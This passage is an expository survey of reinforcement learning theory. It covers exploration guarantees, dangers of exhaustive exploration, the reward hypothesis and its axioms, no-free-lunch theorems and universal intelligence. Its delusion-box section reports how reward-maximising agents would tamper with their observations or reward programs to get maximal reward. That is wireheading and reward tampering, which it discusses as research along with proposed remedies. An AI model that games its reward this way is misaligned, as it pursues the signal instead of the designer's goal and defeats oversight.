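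The guarantee implies very little about any finite time. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, about 90 percent of the discount weight falls on the next 22 steps, and a burst has a one in four million chance of producing a particular sequence of 22 actions. The number of bursts grows only as the logarithm of time, so four million bursts take about $e^{4{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

The discount determines how long the bursts must be. With a fixed discount factor, the agent's effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries nearly all the weight, never changes, and bursts of length $\log n$ eventually exceed it. With the weight $1/(k(k+1))$ at step $k$, half of the remaining weight at step 1,000 lies beyond step 2,000. An agent at step $t$ then has to test runs of about $t$ steps. If it keeps doing so, each test takes up about half of all its steps by the time the test ends, and its average loss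 doesn't vanish. If it stops testing, it may miss a reward that such a run would unlock.

No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, so Lattimore and Hutter's policy has to be incomputable. One reason it is incomputable is that no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could succeed. For smaller classes that a program can list, such as finite deterministic MDPs with rational rewards, their policy becomes computable given a source of coin tosses. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality for agents that act on favourable hypotheses, but only in finite classes and in compact ones, which finitely many environments can approximate to any accuracy.

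### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandits in 1933. The method explores without separate bursts of random actions. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent has a prior over a countable class of environments that includes the true one. It draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

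*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains why this works by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. For some, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does little harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give, and the agent discovers this when it follows their optimal policies. The rest predict too little reward, and the agent lowers their probability whenever it earns more than they predict. The agent never rules out the true environment, so it still draws that environment from time to time.

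Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of the class. An agent that meets this standard, called asymptotic optimality in mean, can still make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as their probability goes to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality also allows infinitely many, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. Neither standard implies the other. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues cite their paper as showing that it is.

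It isn't strongly optimal. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, a safe action earns 1/2 at every step, while a two-move detour earns nothing. In each of infinitely many alternative environments, the detour becomes the best choice from some later step on. The agent can never rule out all of these environments, so it sets out on the detour infinitely often. After one move, it would do best to turn back, but it is committed to the policy it drew. With $\gamma=0.9$, it loses at least 0.045 every time. Leike and colleagues expect drawing a new environment at every step to help.

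Thompson sampling can also explore more than is worthwhile. Suppose one arm of a bandit is known to give a reward of 0.99, one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. An agent that always pulls the known arm loses only 1 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, which loses about 50 in reward. It then gains only 0.01 per step over the known arm, so it needs thousands of steps to make up for the loss.

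To get from asymptotic optimality to low regret, Leike and colleagues have to rule out traps. An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu\!\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\nu\!\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Both terms give the value of acting optimally from step $t$ onwards. In the first term, the agent has also acted optimally before step $t$, and in the second it has followed $\pi$, which may be the worst possible policy. In a recoverable environment, the effect of past mistakes on this value therefore tends to zero as $t$ grows. In the example with two doors, the difference stays at 1 forever.

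A policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Sublinear regret means that the policy's average loss per step goes to zero, but the theorem gives no rate.

This last condition permits a fixed discount factor, but recoverability is then very hard to satisfy. Suppose the agent goes ten steps without reward after a mistake. With $\gamma=0.9$, those steps account for 65 percent of the remaining weight whenever the mistake happens, so the damage never shrinks. With the weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which Leike and colleagues suggest, the horizon grows, and ten steps account for about 5 percent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5 percent at step 1,000,000. With a growing horizon like this, a finite POMDP is recoverable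 if the agent can always get back to the states that matter.

Without recoverability, even a policy that knows the environment and maximises discounted value can have linear regret. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and cannot go back. The first gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing, and the second gives 1/2 per step for ever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the normalised discounted value is 0.65 for the first door and 0.5 for the second. The optimal discounted policy therefore takes the first door, and after 1,000 steps it has earned 10 instead of 500.

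### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

Leike and colleagues remark that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one of them hides a treasure. Cohen and colleagues turn this remark into a theorem about agents that are strongly optimal in all computable environments. The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

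An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$. It becomes inaccessible when such situations stop recurring. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the power to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation.

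The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must perform every sequence of actions infinitely often if it keeps getting the opportunity. Suppose it performed some dangerous sequence only ten times. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh trial and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable and consistent with everything the agent has seen. Whenever the agent could make the eleventh trial, the optimal value in this environment is close to 1, but the agent's own value stays below that. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. If each trial of the dangerous sequence destroys the agent with probability 0.01, its chance of surviving 500 trials is about 0.7 percent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

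Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, provided that the opportunities occur a positive fraction of the time. Random exploration at a constant rate has the same consequence, without assuming optimality. Kim and Lee's agent explores this way, so it eventually performs any short sequence of actions that a recurring situation allows.

The result depends mainly on the size of the class of environments. An agent has to take the eleventh trial seriously only because it must do well in every computable environment, including one that rewards the eleventh jump off a cliff. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, which means he did not meet the definition of asymptotic optimality. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI either, because AIXI may decide that further exploration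 isn't worth the risk.

"Incapacitated" is also a stronger word than the mathematics justifies, because destruction becomes inaccessible both to an agent in a locked cell and to one whose surroundings have become safe. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, but they argue that for a person or a car's autopilot, being unable to reach a state of destruction would mean a huge loss of ordinary abilities.

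### Safer ways to explore

Cohen and colleagues list several proposals for safer exploration. An agent can restrict itself to actions from which it can probably return, give extra weight to bad outcomes, practise in a simulator, or ask for help in unfamiliar states. Most of these require some knowledge of the dangers in advance. An agent needs a model of where its actions lead to judge whether it can return, and in a simulator it can learn to avoid only the traps that the programmers included.

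A mentor can supply the missing knowledge. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Kosoy considered finite MDPs with a mentor who always has some chance of choosing the best action. In this setting, an agent can keep its total regret bounded, however long it runs, if it takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there.

That method needs states that recur, so Cohen and colleagues designed another agent, Mentee, for all computable environments. Mentee explores only by letting the mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's if its horizon is bounded and its prior gives some weight to the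 mentor's true policy.

They tested a simplified Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than simplified versions of Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that explores when it expects to learn enough. These three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor in about 7 percent of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the traps were the only danger in exploring, and its mentor already knew where they were.

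Mentee's guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from Mentee's current position. If Mentee falls into a trap while acting on its own judgement, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and they warn that Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on a wrong belief.

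## Reward, goals and what a single number can express

So far, the environments have come with a reward attached, but in practice a designer has to translate a goal into numbers. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in his reward hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

Whether this is true depends on what counts as a successful translation. A reward might only have to make the desired policy optimal, or it might have to rank every policy in the order the designer prefers. Since the agent receives the reward as a signal, it also matters whether maximising the signal is the same as achieving the goal.

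### Making one policy optimal

If a goal is a policy that picks one action in each state, the hypothesis is true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the designer can give a reward of +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. The designer must already know the right action in every state, so this reward doesn't help work out what to do.

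It also ranks imperfect policies badly. Suppose a warehouse robot should carry boxes for 100 steps. A policy that does so for 99 steps and then drives down a staircase earns 98, while one that stands still throughout earns −100. Most designers would prefer the robot that stands still. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that such comparisons matter because learning algorithms often can't find the optimal policy in a complex environment. The reward then has to correctly rank the policies they do find.

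### The five axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a reward can express in this stronger sense. They first fix the meaning of the hypothesis with four assumptions:

1. A goal is a preference relation on probability distributions over finite histories. These histories contain observations and actions but no rewards.
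2. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, its distribution over histories always ranks at least as high.
3. Maximising reward means comparing policies by their expected discounted sums, again from some number of steps onwards. The reward $r$ and the discount $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, depend only on the latest observation and action.
4. The hypothesis holds if, for every goal, some $r$ and $\gamma$ put all policies in the same order as the goal does.

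A reward that depends only on the latest step is called a Markov reward. The discount may vary from step to step, so the third assumption covers a fixed discount factor, an undiscounted total and a game that ends.

The theorem needs five axioms about the preferences. Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are distributions over histories, and $t$ is a single step (one observation and one action).

- *Completeness.* Of any two distributions, at least one is as good as the other.
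- *Transitivity.* If $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- *Independence.* $A$ is at least as good as $B$ exactly when a gamble between $A$ and $C$ is at least as good as the same gamble with $B$ in place of $A$.
- *Continuity.* If $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- *Temporal indifference.* Putting the step $t$ in front of both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$.

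John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the first four axioms hold exactly when some utility function $u$ ranks distributions by its expected value. With these four axioms, the designer could already use the change in utility at each step as a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole history. Adding temporal indifference makes a Markov reward possible.

Preferences have no obvious unit of strength, so Bowling and colleagues express this axiom with gambles, where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as":

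$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Let $A$ be a history in which a robot delivers a parcel, $B$ one in which it fails, and $t$ an hour's wait. With $\gamma(t)=1$, the first gamble gives an even chance of "wait, then deliver" or "fail at once," and the second gives an even chance of "wait, then fail" or "deliver at once." Both gambles give a half chance of waiting and a half chance of delivery, and the axiom requires indifference between them. With $\gamma(t)=1/2$, the odds of waiting become two to one in both gambles. A two-thirds chance of late delivery balances a one-third chance of prompt delivery, so the hour's wait halves the value of delivery.

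The theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

To prove this, let the empty history have utility 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the step $t$ alone. When $B$ is the empty history, the indifference above becomes this formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, then $u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)$ and $u(t\cdot B)-\gamma(t)u(B)$ both equal $r(t)$, and rearranging gives the indifference.

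Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, the five axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for a Markov reward to express a goal. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward has therefore accepted all five, knowingly or not, and a single reasonable goal that breaks one refutes the hypothesis in this form. However, the preferences range over all distributions of histories, including ones that no policy can produce in a given environment. If a goal breaks an axiom only among those distributions, a reward may still rank the policies correctly in that environment.

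### Reward multipliers

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had proved a related theorem a year earlier. They replace temporal indifference with memorylessness, the condition that the past never changes which of two futures is better. Memorylessness isn't enough to make utility a sum of rewards, though it sounds like the natural counterpart of a Markov reward. Each step must also have a positive multiplier $m(t)$, which scales everything after that step.

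In a simple game, two doors lead to the same final room, where the player takes a prize worth either 3 or 1. One door doubles the value of whatever follows, so the four possible histories are worth 6, 2, 3 and 1. The player takes the larger prize whichever door they used, so the choice doesn't depend on the past. But no fixed rewards for the doors and prizes add up to these values, because the difference between the two prizes would have to be 4 behind one door and 2 behind the other. A multiplier of 2 for the doubling door and 1 for the plain one gives the correct values.

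To remove the multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition called additivity. It implies that the designer can improve one part of a history without looking at the others. They also consider goals for which only the final state matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Together with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each condition gives utility a particular form:

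| Added condition | Utility of a history |
|---|---|
| None | Any number for each whole history |
| Memorylessness | Reward now plus a positive multiplier times the utility of the rest |
| Temporal indifference | Reward now plus a discount between 0 and 1 times the utility of the rest |
| Additivity | Plain sum of rewards |
| Only the end points matter | A number for the last state minus a number for the first |

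Bowling and colleagues' discount is therefore a multiplier of at most 1. It still works for the two doors, because halving the prizes behind the plain door has the same effect as doubling those behind the other door.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from tasks instead of axioms. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that policies and rewards can't depend on earlier history. A designer may specify a task by naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories of a fixed length. For example, a ranking of trajectories can express the task of reaching the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. For each of the three types, Abel and colleagues prove that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function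 can express.

One small case covers the first two types. A robot alternates between rooms X and Y whatever it does, and in each room it sets a lamp to red or green. The designer accepts exactly two policies, red in both rooms and green in both rooms. Let $V_{RG}$ be the value of choosing red in X and green in Y, and name the other values in the same way. Since the robot's actions don't affect where it goes, each value is a contribution from X plus a contribution from Y, and therefore

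$$V_{RR}+V_{GG}=V_{RG}+V_{GR}.$$

If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value $V^*$, each side equals $2V^*$. Neither mixed policy can be worth more than $V^*$, so both must be worth exactly $V^*$. Every policy is then optimal, including the two the designer wanted to exclude. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help, because if both were better than both mixed policies, the left side would be larger than the right, contradicting the equation.

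That weaker standard does help with other tasks. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except choosing green in both rooms. By the same equation, no reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. But with a reward of 1 for red, 0 for green and $\gamma=0.9$, the acceptable policies are worth 10, about 5.3 and about 4.7, and the unacceptable one is worth 0.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of the matching task to temporal indifference. The designer prefers red in Y after red in X, but green in Y after green in X. A discount can weaken the preference between two continuations but can't reverse it.

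Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer can check in advance whether a suitable reward exists, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often it visits each state. Each requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality, and a standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

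The usual reply is to add information to the state. If the state includes the colour of the last lamp, a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise expresses the task. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others gives a general construction of this kind. Adding information makes many goals expressible, but it also makes learning harder. Remembering one lamp doubles the number of states, and remembering ten multiplies it by 1,024. If the state contains the whole history, no state ever recurs, and the learner can't estimate the value of an action by averaging over earlier visits.

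### Incomparable values, risk and several objectives

Some goals violate completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes can be compared, and extra memory can't fix this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the axiom using the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on incomparable values. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Incomparability differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between two careers would choose either one if it paid an extra dollar a year, while someone who can't compare them may remain undecided. A working robot still has to act, and its actions will trade one value against another. A defender of completeness can point to this, but it shows only that some ranking fits the robot's behaviour, not that the designer held that ranking.

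Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher expected reward, at 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the first. If utility is the square root of the total reward, the first policy has the higher expected utility, since $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ and $\tfrac12\sqrt{11}\approx1.66$. Preferences based on this utility satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but the utility isn't a sum of Markov rewards. The first 5 points add 2.24 to it and the next 5 add only 0.93, so the reward for an action depends on how much the agent has already earned. Recording the running total in the state makes the reward Markov.

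The economist Maurice Allais raised a problem for the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. This pair of preferences violates the axiom, because the second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of a million removed from both options. Bowling and colleagues answer evidence of human irrationality by separating goals from the behaviour of those who pursue them. That answer works if the choices are mistakes, but not if avoiding a 1 percent chance of regret is part of what people want.

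In their example of risk, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the score is the average total minus a large enough penalty on its variance, the best policy always makes the total 1, which requires remembering the first number. If the state includes that number, a reward can make this policy optimal. But no reward can reproduce the score's whole ranking, because the penalty still violates independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a guaranteed total of 2 beats a guaranteed total of 1, but an even chance of 2 or 1 scores only $1.5-4\times0.25=0.5$ and loses to a guaranteed 1.

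Designers also often have several objectives. Suppose a taxi can give two rides to the north of a city, two rides to the south, or toss a coin between these plans, and the designer wants to maximize the expected number of rides for whichever side expects fewer. The first two plans score 0 and the coin toss scores 1. If the reward instead adds up the rides with a fixed weight for each side, the coin toss is worth the average of the other two plans, so it can never beat both.

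Skalse and Abate prove that this holds generally. If a single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't express strict priorities, protecting the worst-off objective, counting how many targets are met, or maximising one quantity subject to a minimum for another. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from similar axioms about a group's preferences. The independence axiom fails again in the taxi example, because a coin toss between two equally bad plans is better than either. Preferring the toss because it is fairer doesn't look like a mistake in reasoning, so it is a stronger objection to the hypothesis than Allais's gambles are.

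Other goals don't fit the first assumption. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Two robots may have identical histories even though an unseen door has locked behind one of them, so any preference over histories must rank them equally. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and prove that scalar Markov rewards typically can't express them.

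### Goals that are infinitely far apart

In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) objects to using real numbers for rewards. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of the same positive size, however small, will exceed any given number. Goals may lack this property. For example, a robotic surgeon might face an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient.

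Alexander calls a scale accurate if there is a fixed gap $r>0$ such that one thing is significantly worse than another exactly when it scores at least $r$ lower. Suppose the gap is 1, the first procedure scores 0 and killing the patient scores −100. The second procedure then scores at most −1, the third at most −2, and the 102nd at most −101. The 102nd procedure would then be significantly worse than killing the patient, which contradicts the ranking. The same argument works for any gap and any finite score for killing the patient, so no accurate scale exists.

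The proof depends on the fixed gap. Without it, scores of −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on for the procedures, with −1 for death, rank the outcomes correctly. An agent using these scores may still choose badly when outcomes are uncertain. The tenth procedure scores about −0.999, so the agent would prefer a 99 percent chance of killing the patient and a 1 percent chance of doing no harm, which scores −0.99. An outcome infinitely worse than the others violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of it, however small, is worth taking to avoid a lesser harm.

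Replacing infinity with a very large number doesn't always help. In another of Alexander's examples, a red button always gives 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing otherwise. If a million stands in for infinity, the blue button looks better for a long time. But after press 1,048,576, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button earns more over that stretch. The designer could make the blue rewards grow to match, but Alexander objects that this amounts to building the right answer into the reward.

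He suggests giving agents comparisons instead of numbers, or using number systems that contain infinite quantities. The simplest of these rank outcomes by their infinite part first and use the finite part to break ties, which would be enough for the surgeon. Richer systems, such as the surreal numbers, allow endless levels of infinity but are hard to compute with.

How much this matters depends on whether people have such goals. Patients accept operations with a small risk of death to relieve pain, which suggests that they consider death very bad but not infinitely bad. Alexander also gives mathematical examples that clearly involve infinite gaps, such as ranking theories by logical strength. From these he concludes that real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt such tasks. This conclusion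 is less well supported than his theorem, because an agent can learn to attempt a task without a reward that measures it accurately, just as a student can learn to rank theories from a teacher who gives only marks out of ten.

"Reward Is Enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, broadens this reply by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that needs food all winter, for example, has to perceive, remember and plan. On this view, one simple reward in a rich enough world could produce abilities that nobody rewarded separately. This hypothesis concerns which abilities a reward can produce, while the theorems above concern which goals it can express. Even if it is right, no Markov reward on the original states will single out the two matching-lamp policies. Similarly, learning to understand fairness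 through some other reward doesn't make fairness the agent's goal.

### The delusion box

Even a reward that ranks histories perfectly must reach the agent through its inputs, and the agent may be able to interfere with them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) give an agent modelled on AIXI a delusion box, a program $d$ that replaces each observation $o$ with $d(o)$ before the agent receives it. Since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can set the program to output the maximum reward at every step.

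Suppose the maximum reward is 1 per step, honest work earns 0.6 per step, and $\gamma=0.9$. Working is then worth 6 in total, and living in the box is worth 10. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the box existing, and looking for it takes one step without reward, then looking is worth $0.9\,[10p+6(1-p)]$. This exceeds 6 when $p$ is above 1/6. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold falls to about 0.015, so the less the agent discounts future reward, the more readily it looks for the box.

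Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent. The reward-maximising agent uses the box for the reason just given. The goal-seeking agent uses it to produce the observation that signals success, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it can't yet predict, behaves entirely as expected, since it learns little from a program it wrote itself. Bill Hibbard remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments about the first three agents are formal in style but not complete proofs. Still, the argument about the reward-maximising agent is hard to dispute if the agent understands what the box does and judges plans only by the reward it will receive.

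The agent in the box is correctly maximising the quantity its designer specified. But the designer wanted a state of the world, such as a clean room, and rewarded an observation that usually accompanies it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward the agent receives, $r$, from the reward it should have received, $\check r$, by writing $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ describes any distortion in the state $s$. Ordinarily $d_s$ changes nothing, so the two rewards are equal. If the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, then $r=1$ whatever $\check r$ is.

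The axioms do not prevent this. In the basic version of their theorem, Bowling and colleagues define goals over the agent's own observations and actions, so a history with a clean room can be identical to one with a convincing illusion of it. They also prove a version in which goals are defined over the observations of the designer, who may see more than the agent. The designer can then prefer the real clean room, but the agent still receives the reward through a channel it may be able to tamper with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that an agent may also change the program that computes the reward, or influence the feedback people use to correct that program.

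Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. When such an agent considers the box, its model predicts a dirty room behind a pleasant picture, so the plan scores badly. Hibbard accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The designer also has to specify which part of a learned model represents the clean room, and an error there would again make the agent maximise something other than the intended goal.

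## Scoring an agent over many environments

An agent has a separate value in each environment, so one agent may do better than another in some environments and worse in others. For example, one may play chess superbly and fail at everything else, while another does moderately well at most things. To compare them on one scale, we have to combine each agent's values into a single number, and the obvious way is to take an average.

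Averaging an agent's score over many environments requires giving each environment a weight. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because equal positive weights add up to infinity and weights of zero add up to zero. A finite set of environments can have equal weights, but for at least one large family of problems every method then gets the same score.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

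That family consists of search problems. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) define a problem as a function $f$ from a finite set $X$ of points to a finite set $Y$ of values. In drug design, for example, the points could be mixtures of chemicals and the values could be patients' chances of recovery. A search algorithm looks up the value of one point at a time. It may use the values it has found to choose the next point, but it never looks up the same point twice.

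Let $Y(f,m,a)$ be the sequence of values that algorithm $a$ finds in its first $m$ steps on $f$, and let $c$ be any rule that turns such a sequence into a score. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem in a form equivalent to this one. For any algorithms $a$ and $b$, any $m$, any $c$ and any score $k$,

$$\#\{f : c(Y(f,m,a))=k\}\;=\;\#\{f : c(Y(f,m,b))=k\},$$

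where $f$ ranges over all functions from $X$ to $Y$. The two algorithms get each score on equally many functions, so their average scores are equal too.

There are eight functions from three points, A, B and C, to the values 0 and 1. Suppose a search has two lookups to find a 1. A fixed search looks up A and then B. An adaptive search looks up A, and then C if A was 0 or B if A was 1.

| Values at A, B, C | Fixed search | Adaptive search |
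|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible sequences appears twice in both columns, and both searches find a 1 on six of the eight functions. But the adaptive search does better on 0, 0, 1 and worse on 0, 1, 0. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that the theorem constrains the average, not the result on any single function.

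The table also illustrates the idea of the proof. Of the four functions with a 0 at A, two have a 1 at B and two have a 1 at C, so a 0 at A gives no reason to prefer B to C. Giving all functions equal weight amounts to assuming that the value at each point is chosen independently and uniformly at random. The values already found then carry no information about the rest. On a map like this, the slope would not help a walker find the highest point. Igel and Toussaint report that if $n$ points are best, any search needs $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ steps on average to find one of them. With a single best point among a million, that is about 500,000 steps.

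The no-free-lunch result counts only the steps an algorithm takes, not the time it needs to choose each one. It also assumes finite sets. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), no such theorem holds for functions on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

Giving every function equal weight guarantees a tie, but some unequal weights do too. Igel and Toussaint prove that all algorithms tie under every scoring rule if and only if any two functions that take each value equally often have the same weight. In the example, the three functions with a single 1 must have equal weight, as must the three with two 1s. Many realistic assumptions break this condition. For instance, if the values at neighbouring points can't differ by the full range, rearranging the values of a permitted function can produce one that is too steep to be permitted.

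When the distribution isn't uniform, either algorithm can be better. If 0, 0, 1 is twice as likely as 0, 1, 0, the adaptive search wins, and if the odds are reversed, the fixed search wins. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, therefore treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool and not as a claim about the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets, so anyone who recommends an algorithm has to argue that it fits.

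Wolpert applies this to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the prediction method that does best on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible functions, choosing the method that does worst on that data would give equally good predictions for new cases. Wolpert points out that the usual preference for cross-validation depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

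### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter make their assumption explicit by giving simple environments more weight. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1. The formula is meant to capture an informal definition that Legg and Hutter distilled from those of psychologists and AI researchers: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

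The value $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ represents the agent's ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter express goals as rewards because a tester can't assume that an agent understands language, just as a dog trainer uses treats because a dog doesn't. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward instead of using a discount factor, because a fixed factor determines how far ahead the agent should plan, and some tasks always require planning further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

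The set $E$ represents the wide range of environments. It includes only the computable ones because most others have no structure for an agent to learn.

The weights represent Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Intelligence tests already rely on it. The correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is taken to be 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that prefers simple explanations will sometimes be wrong, so the measure has to reward the preference on average. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner offers a player twenty banknotes one at a time and hands over each one if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is plainly the intelligent answer, but this questioner shoots any player who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed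 the pattern might say no and survive.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. An environment with intricate rules is complex, but if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, no agent can fail in it. Occam's razor applies to the agent's hypotheses about its environment, so the weight depends on the environment's complexity.

Legg and Hutter check the measure on agents whose ranking seems clear. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess. The simple learner misses some easy patterns, such as a reward for never repeating the last action, so a version that remembers two steps scores higher. A version that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. For example, it will climb a playground slide even though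 climbing earns no reward, because climbing and then sliding down earns more than five times as much as resting at the bottom for two steps.

These rankings are plausible, but Legg and Hutter don't prove them in full. A longer memory means a larger table, which takes longer to fill, so the learner with more memory can earn less reward in environments where the extra memory is useless.

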